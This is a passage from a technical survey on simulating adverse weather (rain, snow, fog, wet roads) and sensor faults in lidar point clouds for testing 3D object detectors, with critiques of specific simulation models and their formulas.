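Like Hahner and colleagues' fog model, LISA can't add a point to a beam that recorded none, although a real drop in such a beam would have no other echo to compete with. *REHEARSE-3D* (2025), a dataset of artificial rain, uses another rain model and can add these points. It uses the sensor's known firing angles to find the beams that returned nothing and enters them as points at maximum range with zero intensity. If the model places a detectable drop in one of these beams, the drop becomes a new point; otherwise the beam stays empty.

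### What happens when the rain rate is zero

At a rain rate of zero, a rain simulator should return the clear scan unchanged. LISA's printed algorithm doesn't.

With no rain, α is 0 and there are no drops, so the algorithm only checks whether the target's echo reaches P_min. Kilic and colleagues set R_max to 120 metres for KITTI, which makes P_min equal to 0.9/120², or 6.25 × 10⁻⁵. A point at 50 metres with a reflectivity of 0.1 has a power of 0.1/50², or 4 × 10⁻⁵, so the algorithm deletes it even though the sensor detected it in the clear scan.

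The rule removes many points even in dry weather, because it drops every point with a reflectivity below 0.9 · (R/R_max)². This limit is 0.06 at 30 metres, 0.16 at 50 metres and 0.40 at 80 metres. Rain of 10 mm/h raises the limit at 50 metres only from 0.16 to 0.18, so a tester who counts every missing point as rain damage is mostly counting points that would have disappeared in dry weather too.

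The range noise has a similar problem. If P_min is the noise level, a surface at 50 metres that reflects half the light gets a random error of 3.6 centimetres with no rain and 3.8 centimetres at 10 mm/h. The recorded range already includes the real sensor's error, so LISA effectively adds most of the noise a second time.

The threshold comes from a rain model in *Predicting the Influence of Rain on LIDAR in ADAS* (Goodin, Carruth and colleagues, 2019). It made sense there because the model was applied to scans from a driving simulator, and a simulated sensor must be given a detection limit. KITTI's scans come from a real sensor that had already discarded the echoes it couldn't detect. If a scan contains a point at 50 metres with a recorded value of 0.1, then either the sensor can detect weaker echoes than its stated maximum range implies, or 0.1 is not the surface's true reflectivity. Both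 are plausible for the HDL-64E because its internal gain is unknown.

*Sunshine to Rainstorm* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) repeats the problem. It combines simulated splashes from passing vehicles with LISA's threshold, but the power it compares with that threshold is intensity divided by range squared. This doesn't include the rain rate, so the rule deletes the same faint points in a drizzle and in a downpour. (The paper also misprints the threshold as 0.9 times R_max², which would delete practically everything, instead of 0.9 divided by R_max².) Huang and colleagues nevertheless found their scans closer to real rain than LISA's, so a simulator can apparently remove a realistic number of points even when its rule ignores how hard it is raining.

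Released code may not match a printed algorithm, so a tester should run the same zero-rain check on the software itself. This is especially worthwhile for *Lidar light scattering augmentation*, a LISA package on PyPI at version 0.0.1, because it has no project description.

The check is useful for any transformation, not just rain. In a metamorphic test, the source and follow-up scans are supposed to differ only by the simulated condition. If the transformation changes the scan even at zero severity, some violations will have nothing to do with the weather, and the tester can't tell which. The check only compares two point clouds, so it needs no labels, recordings of bad weather or detector. Hahner and colleagues' fog simulation nearly passes, because when α is 0 the true echo keeps its full strength and the fog reflects nothing. Only their final stretching of the intensities can then alter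 the scan.

A tester could repair the LISA test in two fairly simple ways. The first is to estimate the detection limit from the weakest echoes in the clear recordings, so that no recorded point starts below it. The second is to use LISA's output at zero rain as the source scan and its output at 10 mm/h as the follow-up. Both scans would then have the same artificial gaps, and the rain would account for most of the remaining difference. The random noise would still differ unless the tester used the same random numbers for both scans. The second repair doesn't need a new threshold, but it tests the detector on a scan with fewer points than the sensor recorded.

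### Goodin: one formula fitted to measured intensities

A model can also behave well at zero and be badly wrong at 10 mm/h. Goodin and colleagues wanted a model that needed only the rain rate and the sensor's maximum range. They took measurements by another group of how much rain weakened the intensities from a Velodyne VLP-16, a 16-beam sensor, and fitted

α = 0.01 · rate^0.6 per metre

The exponent is close to the one in the 1985 formula that Kilic and colleagues used, but the values of α are 26 to 30 times higher. The table shows how much of the echo from a surface 50 metres away remains under each formula.

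| Rain rate | 1985 formula | Goodin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm/h | 97% | 37% |
| 5 mm/h | 91% | 7% |
| 10 mm/h | 86% | 1.9% |
| 25 mm/h | 77% | 0.1% |

Goodin and colleagues' α at 10 mm/h corresponds to fog with a visibility of 75 metres, but drivers can see much further than that in such rain. The fitted measurements may well be accurate, but the fit attributes all the lost intensity to the air, and some of it could have another cause, such as wet targets reflecting less light. *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists inaccurate attenuation among the weaknesses of physics-based weather models. For rain, the disagreement is larger than any difference between light and heavy showers.

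The range noise is also too strong. Goodin and colleagues give it a standard deviation of

σ = 0.02 · R · (1 − exp(−rate))²

The formula gives zero without rain and approaches 2% of the distance once the rain exceeds a few millimetres an hour. At 50 metres, that is 1 metre, compared with about 4 centimetres in LISA. Yet almost all errors in the measurements behind the formula were smaller than 2%. If 2% is the standard deviation of a normal distribution, about a third of the errors are larger. The back of a distant car becomes a cloud of points that can be several metres deep.

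Goodin and colleagues' model produces no false returns because they judged from earlier studies that drops were very unlikely to cause them. LISA's calculations partly support this, since the chance of a false return is small for any one beam. But when a scan has more than a hundred thousand beams, that small chance is no longer a good reason to omit false returns.

In their own simulation, Goodin and colleagues drove a virtual car with an HDL-64E towards a concrete barrier about 1 metre high and 2 metres wide. A simple clustering program looked for the barrier and needed only two points to report an obstacle. The number of points in the scan fell sharply as the rain increased, but the detection distance didn't change until the rate reached 17 mm/h, and at 45 mm/h it had fallen by only 6 metres. The detection distance was already short in clear weather, partly because of the spacing of the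 beams and the difficulty of separating the barrier from the ground.

A neural network that has to recognise the shape of a car is more easily disrupted. Kilic and colleagues found that detectors lost far more accuracy in rain simulated with Goodin and colleagues' model than in LISA's rain, and concluded that Goodin and colleagues' model overestimates the effect of rain. The attenuation and range noise described above are enough to explain the larger loss.

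The choice of rain rates can also exaggerate the damage. Goodin and colleagues note that natural rain rarely exceeds 25 mm/h. Kilic and colleagues drew each scan's rate from an exponential distribution with a parameter of 0.05. Under the usual definition of that parameter, the average rate is 20 mm/h and nearly 30% of scans get more than 25 mm/h.

### Teufel: drops that block the beam

In *Simulating Realistic Rain, Snow, and Fog Variations For Comprehensive Performance Characterization*, Teufel, Volk and colleagues (2022) model rain by filling the space around the sensor with spheres and checking which ones lie in the path of a beam. The spheres are up to 6 millimetres wide, the largest stable size for a raindrop. The model does not calculate the power of any echo.

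The method represents each beam by 100 rays, in five rings of 20, spread over a cone 2 milliradians wide. If more than 15% of the rays hit drops, the algorithm moves or deletes the beam's point. It moves the point to a single drop if that drop accounts for more than 80% of the hits. Otherwise it deletes the point, on the assumption that several drops have scattered the light without producing one clear echo. An earlier version by Hasirlioglu and colleagues could only move points towards the sensor, not delete them.

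The algorithm bases the intensities of false points on recordings of artificial rain in a weather chamber. In these recordings, 99.3% of the false points had less than 0.5% of the maximum intensity, so the algorithm gives each simulated false point a random value in that range. The recordings are a useful check on LISA, in which a 1-millimetre drop at 1.5 metres returns 0.1% of the light. Teufel and colleagues reduce the intensity of all other points by 10%, because wet surfaces reflect less.

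That reduction is the same at every distance and rain rate, so the model as described dims points by 10% even at zero rain, when it leaves their positions unchanged. It also ignores the brightness of the target. A drop is as likely to hide a licence plate as a black tyre at the same distance, whereas in LISA the plate could still be detected if its return were stronger than the drop's.

Each of the five rings has 20 rays, whatever its size, so the rays are most crowded in the middle of the beam. A 2-millimetre drop in the centre of the beam, just under 5 metres away, covers about 4% of the cross-section but blocks the whole inner ring, or 20% of the rays, which moves the lidar point to the drop. The same drop near the edge of the beam would probably change nothing. *DenoiseCP-Net* (2025), a system for vehicles that share their lidar data, uses this rain model but incorrectly describes the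 rays as covering the beam evenly.

*DenoiseCP-Net* also lists the rain rate and the number of drops per volume as separate settings. In the Marshall–Palmer distribution, the rate determines the number of drops. A test report that gives only "4 mm/h" therefore specifies LISA's rain, apart from the random draw, but may not specify the rain in *DenoiseCP-Net*.

### The same method for snow, and a different one for fog

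Fog contains about 100,000 times as many droplets as rain, so Teufel and colleagues couldn't trace rays through it and used probabilities instead. Their algorithm alters a point at distance d with probability 1 − exp(−εd), either deleting it or moving it close to the sensor. ε depends on visibility, and they chose it to make simulated scans resemble real ones from a fog chamber.

Two measures of the resemblance gave very different values of ε. The chamfer distance adds up the squared distances between each point and its nearest neighbour in the other scan. The other measure compares how many points the two scans have at each distance from the sensor. At a visibility of 80 metres, a car 30 metres away keeps about 3% of its points with the first value of ε and 19% with the second. If the car had 110 points in clear weather, that would leave 3 or 21. A detector could miss the car in one simulation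 and find it in the other, although both are best fits to the same fog.

The fit also fails in light fog, where its formula gives a negative average distance for the false points. This happens at visibilities above 271 metres with one measure and 385 metres with the other.

For snow, Teufel and colleagues used ray tracing again, with different thresholds. A point changes only if at least 60% of the rays hit flakes, and it becomes a false point if a single flake receives at least 20% of those hits. A partly blocked beam is therefore more likely to keep its original point than in rain, and a heavily blocked one is more likely to produce a false return than a gap. They also raised the intensity of the remaining points by 25% for snow-covered surfaces, because snowy roads in the recordings were brighter than clear ones.

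## Falling snow and wet roads

Teufel and colleagues' snow model counts how many rays the flakes block but doesn't calculate echo strength. *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2022) calculates an echo for every flake in the beam and adds the echoes up. Its model reuses the received-signal equation from the 2021 fog model, but with separate opaque spheres instead of a uniform medium. The paper also simulates wet roads, because snow melts on salted roads and leaves a film of water that reflects the laser away from the sensor.

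### A flat disc of flakes for each ring

The algorithm gives each of the sensor's 64 rings its own flat disc of snow, centred on the sensor and 80 metres in radius. The algorithm draws flakes one at a time, each with a random position and diameter, and rejects any that would overlap a flake already there. Each disc represents a slice through a three-dimensional snowfall, so it cuts most flakes off-centre and they look narrower than they are.

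The algorithm stops when the flakes cover the right share of the disc:

share = snowfall rate / (flake density × fall speed)

The snowfall rate is in millimetres of water per hour, and the density is relative to water. At the same rate, slower flakes fill more of the air because they stay in it longer. If snow with a tenth of the density of water falls at a rate of 1 mm/h and a speed of 1.6 metres per second, the flakes cover 1.7 millionths of the disc, or about 350 square centimetres out of 20,000 square metres.

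The diameters come from the Gunn–Marshall distribution, an exponential formula like the one for rain. It gives the sizes of the drops that the flakes would melt into, which are smaller than the flakes. *DenoiseCP-Net* therefore multiplies the diameters by a factor between 1 for wet, compact snow and 5 for dry, branching flakes. The paper's supplement, *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection (Supplementary Materials)* (2022), has no such factor, but it first converts the snowfall rate into a much higher rain rate, from 1 to 9 mm/h in this example. This makes the flakes nearly three times as wide, which roughly makes up for the missing factor. The average flake is about 1.1 millimetres wide, and a disc holds about 26,000 of them.

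### Adding up the echoes

For each recorded point, the algorithm finds the flakes that lie in a wedge 3 milliradians wide between the sensor and the point. It works out the angle θ_j that each flake blocks. A flake at distance R_j then contributes

P_j(R) = C_A P₀ · ρ_s · (θ_j / Θ) · ξ(R_j) / R_j² · sin²(π(R − R_j) / cτ_H)

for R between R_j and R_j + cτ_H, and nothing elsewhere. C_A, P₀ and ξ are the hardware constant, peak power and overlap from the fog model. Θ is the full angle of the beam, and ρ_s is the reflectivity of a flake, which Hahner and colleagues set to 0.9. The target's echo has the same form, with the target's own reflectivity and distance and the angle θ₀ that the flakes leave free.

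A snowflake 5 millimetres wide and 5 metres from the sensor covers a third of the beam, which is 15 millimetres wide there. The other two thirds reach a target at 40 metres. The flake reflects 90% of the light that hits it, and the target reflects half. Without the factors that both echoes share, the flake's echo peaks at 0.9 × (1/3) / 5², or 0.012, and the target's at 0.5 × (2/3) / 40², or 0.00021. The flake's echo is 58 times stronger, so the sensor reports a point at 5 metres.

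The pulse width τ_H is 10 nanoseconds, half the value in the fog model, so each echo spreads over 3 metres and nearby echoes overlap. If two flakes at 5 and 6 metres return equally strong echoes, the sum has a single peak at 5.5 metres, one and a half times as high as either echo alone. The simulated sensor reports a point there, although there is no flake at that distance. LISA compares the echoes one by one and would place the point at one of the flakes.

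### Undoing the sensor's calibration

The equation needs received power, but the sensor in these recordings, a version of the HDL-64E, reports an intensity that it has already corrected:

i = P_R + f_s · |f_o − (1 − R/R_max)|²

P_R is the received power and R_max is the maximum range. The focal slope f_s and focal offset f_o describe how well each laser is focused at different distances, and both come from the factory calibration. The full algorithm has six steps.

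1. It selects the points of one ring and loads that laser's calibration values and the ring's disc of flakes.
2. It lists the flakes in each point's beam. If there are none, the point stays exactly as it was.
3. It subtracts the calibration correction from the recorded intensity to get the target's received power.
4. It calculates the echoes of the target and all the flakes, and adds them.
5. It finds the highest peak and subtracts 1.5 metres, because each echo peaks half its length behind the object. The point moves along its beam to this range.
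6. It adds the calibration correction for the new range and stores the result as the new intensity.

The third step uses the target's recorded intensity, while the strength of a flake's echo starts from 0.9 times the highest intensity the laser can report. The target's brightness therefore matters, unlike in the fog model, and a licence plate can return a stronger echo than a flake that would hide a tyre.

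Two details in the paper need checking before anyone reimplements the method. Hahner and colleagues again set the target's reflectivity to 10⁻⁶/π. This value cancels out of the target's echo, because the algorithm both divides and multiplies by it. But a program that used it for targets and 0.9 for flakes in the same formula would make the flakes almost three million times too bright. The sixth step, as printed, also multiplies the correction by the laser's maximum intensity, which the third step doesn't do. A simple check is to put a negligibly small flake in a beam and see whether the point keeps its original intensity.

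### What the flat disc changes

In the worked example, the flake covers a third of the beam's width. A real beam also has height, so the flake would cover only a ninth of its cross-section. LISA uses this squared share, which makes the flake's echo 14 times stronger than the target's instead of 58 times.

At 5 metres the flake's return is still stronger than the target's, but the choice between the two calculations matters further out. In the flat model, a 5-millimetre flake gives a stronger return than the same target at any distance up to about 17 metres. When calculated by area, the limit falls to about 9.5 metres. For a 1.1-millimetre flake, the limit is about 10 metres in the flat model and 4.5 metres by area.

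Recordings of real snow show false points close to the sensor. *DSOR* (2021), which presents a filter for removing snow from scans, cites measurements in which the chance of detecting a flake followed a log-normal curve with distance, rising quickly and then tailing off. For *3D Roadway Scene Object Detection with LiDARs in Snowfall Conditions* (2025), Farhani, Rahman and colleagues drove a car with a 32-beam Velodyne through moderate and heavy snow. Most false points lay within 10 metres, and there were none in the first half metre. That favours the squared share if large flakes caused most of the false points, but either version would fit if the flakes were about a millimetre in size.

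Real flakes also return very low lidar intensities. Farhani and colleagues found values mostly below 5, with an average of about 1.5, and *Generalizing Unsupervised Lidar Odometry Model from Normal to Snowy Weather Conditions* (2025) reports values mainly between 0 and 2. These low intensities are compatible with a reflectivity of 0.9 because a flake covers only part of the beam. On a scale where 100 is a white surface that fills the beam, a 1.1-millimetre flake at 5 metres with that reflectivity should return about 7 in the flat model and 0.5 if intensity scales with the area covered. The measured average lies between these two values. The 5-millimetre flake would return 30 in the flat model, which is much harder to reconcile with the recordings.

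### How LISA's snow differs

Kilic and colleagues simulate snow with the same algorithm as rain and change only the particle settings. The two snow models therefore treat a recorded point quite differently.

| | LISA | Hahner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dimming | Every point, by exp(−2αR) | Only points with flakes in their beams, by the share blocked |
| False points | The strongest single flake beats the target | The highest peak of the summed echoes comes from flakes |
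| Lost points | Echoes below a limit set by the sensor's maximum range | None |
| Snowfall rate of zero | Removes faint points and adds range noise | Returns the scan unchanged |

Hahner and colleagues present the dimming as the main advantage of their model, since a beam that meets no flake should lose no intensity. This is clearly more realistic near the sensor. In the 1 mm/h example, a flake lies in only about 19% of the beams that end 10 metres away. But the wedge gets wider with distance, and the share rises to 55% at 20 metres and 99% at 50 metres. At long range, practically every point loses some intensity in both models. On average, the flakes block 6% of a beam that ends 50 metres away, but the loss may vary between neighbouring beams from almost nothing to a third.

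Farhani and colleagues fairly object that the model treats the air between flakes as perfectly clear, when fine ice or mist can weaken an echo without producing a separate one. They also wrongly describe the model's flakes as black objects that absorb all light, although the flakes have a reflectivity of 0.9. Their own simulation dims every point according to its distance, as LISA does. For the false points, it copies flake positions from the day of heavy snow and shifts them slightly at random. These positions are realistic for that sensor on that day, but they may not suit another lidar or lighter snow.

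For a metamorphic test, the last row of the table matters most. A tester who uses Hahner and colleagues' snow can attribute every changed point to a particular flake. In LISA's snow, many points disappear because of the detection limit, whatever the weather. Kilic and colleagues' results suggest that this limit may contribute a lot to the drop in detection scores. For cars of moderate difficulty on KITTI, the 3D AP of PV-RCNN fell from 79.40 in clear weather to 56.31 in simulated rain and 56.32 in simulated snow. The easy and hard scores also matched to within 0.03 points. The moderate scores in bird's-eye view differed, at 66.32 in rain and 60.80 in snow, so the scans were not interchangeable. Still, such close agreement in 3D would be surprising if flakes and drops had caused most of the loss.

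The newer model never loses a point, which is not realistic either. Even when flakes block nearly the whole beam in front of a distant car, the algorithm still outputs a point, however weak the strongest echo is. The simulated snow may therefore be too easy a test for a detector that depends on having enough points.

### One snowfall rate with several meanings

In the published comparison of the two models at a snowfall rate of 2.5 mm/h, LISA's scan looks much dimmer, but some of that contrast may come from converting snowfall to rain. LISA takes a rain rate, so Hahner and colleagues convert the snowfall rate before running it. Their table of settings lists 35 mm/h of rain for 2.5 mm/h of snow. By the 1985 rain formula, raising the rate from 2.5 to 35 mm/h would reduce the echo left at 50 metres from 94% to 72%.

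Other users don't convert the rate. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025), a benchmark for driving systems based on vision-language models, applies LISA to the nuScenes dataset with the same rates for rain and snow: 0.20, 1.5625 and 7.29 mm/h. The highest rate is a moderate shower as rain, but as snow measured in water it is nearly three times the top of the range that Hahner and colleagues consider typical. Farhani and colleagues put their heavy snowfall at about 35 mm/h, presumably measuring the depth of fresh snow rather than water.

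Even with a well-defined rate, the simulated intensities may be far from real ones. *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* compared LISA-style snow with real Canadian snow using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 10.48 for the LISA-style snow and 0.27 for a neural network trained on the real recordings. But the LISA-style snow was added to a virtual city with computer-generated intensities, while the network was tested within the Canadian dataset, so the gap reflects the virtual scenes as well as the snow.

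### A film of water on the road

Lidar light hits the road at a very shallow angle. A dry road is rough and scatters some of the light back, but a film of water is smooth and reflects much of it forwards, away from the car. Simulating this requires knowing which points belong to the road and at what angle the light hits them.

Hahner and colleagues first select the points in a box ahead of the car, from 10 to 70 metres away, up to 3 metres to either side and at roughly the height of the road. They fit a plane to these points with RANSAC, a method that fits a plane to each of many small random samples and keeps the one that lies close to the most points. They then treat every point within 0.5 metres of the plane as road.

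For each of these points, the angle between the beam and the vertical of the plane is φ_in. Snell's law gives the direction of the light inside the water:

sin φ_out = (n_in / n_out) · sin φ_in

Here n is the refractive index, which is 1 for air and about 1.33 for water. The Fresnel equations then give the amplitude that the surface reflects, for light polarised perpendicular and parallel to the plane in which the beam bends:

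r_⊥ = (n_in cos φ_in − n_out cos φ_out) / (n_in cos φ_in + n_out cos φ_out)

r_∥ = (n_out cos φ_in − n_in cos φ_out) / (n_out cos φ_in + n_in cos φ_out)

Squaring either one gives the share of power reflected, and the rest enters the water. There it hits the road, which returns a fraction ρ₀. Some of this light escapes towards the sensor, and some bounces between the road and the underside of the surface. Adding up all the bounces gives

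T_total = T_air · ρ₀ · T_water / (1 − ρ₀ · R_water)

T_air and T_water are the shares that pass through the surface on the way in and out, and R_water is the share that the surface reflects back down. The manufacturer doesn't publish the laser's polarisation, so the model uses whichever gives the stronger return. (The printed formula for the transmitted power has a factor upside down, but the light crosses the surface once in each direction and the error cancels.)

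The next table applies these equations to a lidar 1.7 metres above a road that reflects 20% of the light when dry.

| Distance | Angle from vertical | Reflected away at the surface | Share of the dry echo left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 80.2° | 25% | 60% |
| 20 m | 85.1° | 50% | 28% |
| 40 m | 87.6° | 71% | 10% |

These values are for a road completely under water. For a thinner film, the model mixes the wet and dry reflectivities in proportion to γ, the water depth divided by the depth of the road's texture. Hahner and colleagues set the texture depth to 1.2 millimetres. In their example of a real wet motorway, the water is 0.53 millimetres deep, so γ is 0.44 and the echo from the road at 20 metres is 68% as strong as when the road is dry.

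The formula for the mixture seems to have a mistake:

ρ_wet = (1 − γ) · ρ₀ + γ · T_total / cos φ_in

The algorithm has already divided the recorded intensity by cos φ_in to obtain ρ₀, and T_total contains ρ₀, so the second term divides by cos φ_in twice. Implementing the formula as printed would make a flooded road at 20 metres look about three times brighter than a dry one. The simulated scan in the paper correctly loses road points, so the error is probably only in the text.

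The last step deletes each road point whose new intensity is below the noise floor. Hahner and colleagues fit this floor to the recorded scans as a linear function of distance, which largely avoids the problem with LISA's limit. With no water, the intensities don't change, so only points already below the fitted line can disappear.

The 0.5-metre limit is more of a problem because it covers the lowest third of a car 1.5 metres high, along with tyres and pedestrians' shins. The algorithm treats the side of a car as flat road and may delete points from the object that the detector is supposed to find. A tester could lower the limit or, without needing labels, exempt all points inside the boxes that the detector reported for the source scan.

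A detector can also pass a test because the transformation changed too little of its input. *Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) added wet roads to KITTI for a corruption benchmark. None of its seven detectors lost more than 0.01 points of mAP, and PointRCNN gained 1.6. Detectors may hardly use the road surface, or the transformation may have changed few points near the cars. Before calling a detector robust to wet roads, a tester should count the deleted and dimmed points around each car to see which explanation is right.

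### What a dataset has to provide

The official code, *LiDAR snow sim* (2022), includes a calibration file for the sensor used in Seeing Through Fog (STF), the dataset that Bijelic and colleagues recorded. The developers tested the simulation only on STF and state that other datasets require changes to the code. Kong and colleagues adapted the method to KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo. Adapting it to another dataset requires three things that the dataset may not include.

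The first is the calibration of each laser. Without it, the algorithm can't recover the received power and has to treat the recorded intensity as power. Some sensors, such as the VLP-32C, have already corrected the intensity for distance, so a car at 80 metres appears to return as strong an echo as one at 10 metres. The simulation then replaces too few of the distant car's points with snowflakes, making the snow too mild at long range, where the detector has the fewest points per object.

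A user also needs to know which ring each point belongs to. KITTI's files contain only three coordinates and an intensity per point, so the user has to infer the ring from the vertical angle, and errors are likely where neighbouring rings are close together. Using one disc for the whole scan would be worse, because every flake would then block all 64 lasers in its direction and could become a column of false points.

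The wet-road simulation depends on finding the ground, which it does by fitting a plane to the points inside a box. The box is positioned for a lidar mounted about as high as the one in STF. For a lidar 3 metres up on a lorry, the box would contain the sides of other vehicles instead of the road, and the algorithm would fit the plane to those. A single plane also fails where the road climbs, because any stretch more than half a metre above the plane stays dry, however much water the tester specifies. Kong and colleagues avoid some of these errors by taking the road points from semantic labels where a dataset has them, but the test then needs labels.

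The road also needs to be dry in the source scan. In more than 35% of STF recordings, a road sensor measured at least 0.05 millimetres of water, which Hahner and colleagues consider enough to change the intensities noticeably. Simulating a wet road in those scans would exaggerate the loss.

The snowfall simulation can take several seconds per scan, even though it loads its discs from files prepared in advance, with 64 discs for each of eight snow conditions. If a tester always assigns the same disc to the same ring, the flakes are in the same places in every scan. This makes a violation easy to reproduce, but it also means that any car in a position behind a large flake will be behind that flake in every scan. To estimate how often a detector fails in snow, the tester needs to generate new discs or at least shuffle the existing ones among the rings.

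## Lost beams, lower resolution and ranging error

Some sensor faults are much easier to simulate than weather. If one laser in a spinning lidar fails, the scan loses that laser's ring of points and nothing else changes. A tester can therefore produce the faulty scan by deleting the ring from a good one. For other faults, the tester has to guess what the hardware would have recorded.

The table lists the common transformations. The first four largely follow the benchmark by Kong and colleagues.

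| Fault | Change to the scan | Assumption about the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Missing beams | Delete every point on m randomly chosen rings | None, if whole lasers have failed |
| Lower resolution | Keep some of the rings and a fixed share of the points on each | A cheaper sensor differs only in density |
| Incomplete echo | Delete a random share of the points on each vehicle | Weak echoes vanish at random, at any distance |
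| Crosstalk | Move a small random share of all points by a large distance | False points scatter around true ones |
| Ranging error | Move points by a few centimetres | The size and direction of the error |

### Deleting whole beams

Deleting recorded beams is exact. The remaining points keep their positions and intensities, and if m is zero, the scan doesn't change at all.

Kong and colleagues justify the deletion by a different fault, dust and insects stuck to the sensor. The whole head of an HDL-64E spins, so dirt on a lens dims the lasers behind it in every direction. A VLP-32C spins behind a fixed window, where a speck dims many lasers over a narrow range of directions. In both cases weak echoes should disappear before strong ones, so the test represents dead lasers better than dirty ones.

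The choice of beams matters as well as their number. Suppose five neighbouring beams of a 64-beam lidar hit a car. If a tester deletes 48 beams at random, there is a 22% chance that all five are deleted and the car disappears from the scan. If the tester instead keeps every fourth beam, which also leaves 16, at least one of the five always remains.

### Recovering the ring numbers

Since KITTI's files lack ring numbers, a program has to infer them before it can delete a ring. The simplest way is to use each point's elevation angle:

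θ = arctan(z / √(x² + y²))

The program divides KITTI's vertical field of view, from −23.6° to 3.2°, into 64 equal steps and gives each point the number of the nearest step. *LiDAR Distillation* (Wei, Wei and colleagues, 2022) points out that the measured angles are too noisy for this. Deleting wrongly numbered rings leaves short broken lines of points that no real sensor would record. The paper instead uses k-means, an algorithm that groups values around a chosen number of centres. With 64 centres, each should settle on the angle of one beam.

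Clustering still assumes that each beam has a single elevation angle. In *ALICE-LRI*, Soutullo, Yermo and colleagues (2025) explain that this is only approximately true, because the lasers sit at slightly different positions inside the sensor and the published coordinates already include the factory's corrections for these offsets. If a laser is 5 centimetres above the origin of the coordinates, its points appear 0.57° too high at a distance of 5 metres, but only 0.07° too high at 40 metres. The error at 5 metres is larger than the gap between two neighbouring beams. The paper's method estimates the geometry of every beam from the coordinates alone, and it gave every point in KITTI its own place in a grid of beams and firing directions. It needs enough points on each ring, so a tester should run it before deleting any points.

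The order of the points in the file can also give away the rings. KITTI's raw files list the points ring by ring, and *Scan-based Semantic Segmentation of LiDAR Point Clouds* (2020) uses jumps in the azimuth, the horizontal angle, to find where each ring ends. *Filling Missing Values Matters for Range Image-Based Point Cloud Segmentation* (2024) spells out a similar procedure:

1. Calculate the azimuth of every point, from 0° to 360°.
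2. Assign the first point to ring 0.
3. Keep the same ring number for the next point if its azimuth is at least as large as the last one and the increase is no more than a threshold t. Otherwise, start a new ring.

If the threshold t is too small, the method can split one ring into two, because a beam that points above the horizon may return nothing over tens of degrees of open sky. Counting the rings will usually reveal the mistake, since there should be 64. The method also fails if someone has shuffled the points.

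Vehicle motion complicates both approaches. Correcting a scan for this motion shifts its points, so *Scan-based Semantic Segmentation of LiDAR Point Clouds* starts from uncorrected scans. *CAE-LO* (2020) found points outside the HDL-64E's nominal vertical range, attributed them to this motion, and used 69 rows to hold the output of 64 beams.

### From 64 beams to 32 or 16

Once the rings are numbered, a program can keep every second ring to imitate a 32-beam sensor, or every fourth to imitate a 16-beam sensor. A car 1.5 metres high and 40 metres away spans arctan(1.5/40), or about 2.1°, vertically. If its width and the horizontal spacing are the same as in the earlier example, each beam that crosses the car produces about 11 points.

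| Beams kept | Vertical spacing | Beams that meet the car | Average number of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.4° | about 5 | 60 |
| 32 | 0.8° | 2 or 3 | 30 |
| 16 | 1.6° | 1, sometimes 2 | 15 |

A single beam produces one row of points across the back of the car, which shows its width but not its height. At 80 metres the car spans only 1.1° vertically, and about a third of such cars would fall between two of the 16 beams and receive no points. The test's tolerance rule has to allow for this.

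Every fourth beam can be kept in four ways, depending on which ring comes first. A tester can try all four on the same scan to see whether the detector missed a car only because of where the car sat relative to the kept beams.

Cheaper sensors also often record fewer points along each beam. Wei and colleagues count an average of 1,863 points per beam in KITTI and 1,084 in nuScenes. To thin a beam, they sort its points by azimuth and delete points at regular intervals. This is more realistic than random deletion because a spinning lidar fires at regular intervals.

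They also correct for the field of view, because a sensor that spreads its beams over a wider angle has larger gaps. The number of beams to keep is

B′ = B_target × (field of view of the source) / (field of view of the target)

The nuScenes sensor has 32 beams over a vertical field of view of 40°, while Waymo's has 64 over 20°. A Waymo scan should therefore keep 16 beams, not 32, to match the beam density of nuScenes. KITTI's field of view is 26.8°, so matching that density means keeping 21 beams, or roughly every third one.

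### Why a thinned scan is not a scan from a cheaper sensor

Deleting points from a KITTI scan doesn't change the height, maximum range or intensity scale of the HDL-64E that recorded it. A real 16-beam sensor may miss a dark car that the HDL-64E could detect. If the 16-beam sensor is mounted lower, a parked car may hide a cyclist whom the HDL-64E could detect over the car's roof. The two sensors' intensities may also be on different scales, a problem Wei and colleagues avoided by giving their detectors only the coordinates.

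The remaining beams also point in the wrong directions. If the beams were evenly spaced, an average of 1.7 beams from the 32-beam nuScenes sensor would hit the car at 40 metres, compared with 2.5 from a KITTI scan that keeps every second beam. Real sensors often space their beams unevenly, and no regular pattern of deletion reproduces that spacing.

Thinning captures part of the difference between sensors. Wei and colleagues trained a version of the voxel detector SECOND on Waymo and tested it on nuScenes. When trained on full Waymo scans, it had a bird's-eye-view AP of 32.91 for cars. When they thinned the scans to the density of nuScenes and used a detector trained on denser scans to guide the training, the AP rose to 40.66. The original detector scored 67.72 on Waymo, but the two datasets also differ in their cities and car sizes, so the remaining gap doesn't reflect only the difference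 in sensors.

Richter, Faion and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Domain Gap in LiDAR Object Detection Networks*, removed most of these other differences. They mounted 64-beam Hesai and 32-beam Velodyne sensors on the roof of one car, drove 7,800 kilometres through six European countries, and recorded with both types at the same time. They then trained one detector on each type and measured how many points an object needed, on average, to have a 50% chance of being detected.

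| Trained on | Points needed in 64-beam scans | Points needed in 32-beam scans |
|---|---|---|
| 64-beam sensor | 62 | 98 |
| 32-beam sensor | 72 | 70 |

The detector trained on 64 beams needed over 50% more points when they came from the other sensor. If only the number of points mattered, the two values in each row would be equal. The difference could come from the wider gaps between beams, which thinning imitates, or from the other sensor's range, intensity and noise, which thinning doesn't. Richter and colleagues didn't test a thinned 64-beam scan, so their results can't separate the two causes. A tester with such paired recordings could do so fairly easily.

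Detectors also respond unevenly to a change of sensor. In *LiDAR-CS Dataset* (2023), detectors trained on 32 beams performed about as well on 64 beams but much worse on 16. A detector that copes with losing half its beams may still fail when it loses three quarters.

### Weak echoes and crosstalk

Dark paint reflects little near-infrared light, so a lidar can miss parts of a black car. Kong and colleagues simulate this incomplete echo by using labels to find the points on cars, bicycles and motorcycles, then deleting a random percentage of them. They keep the labelled boxes because the vehicles are still there. Without labels, the detector's own boxes from the source scan could again be used instead.

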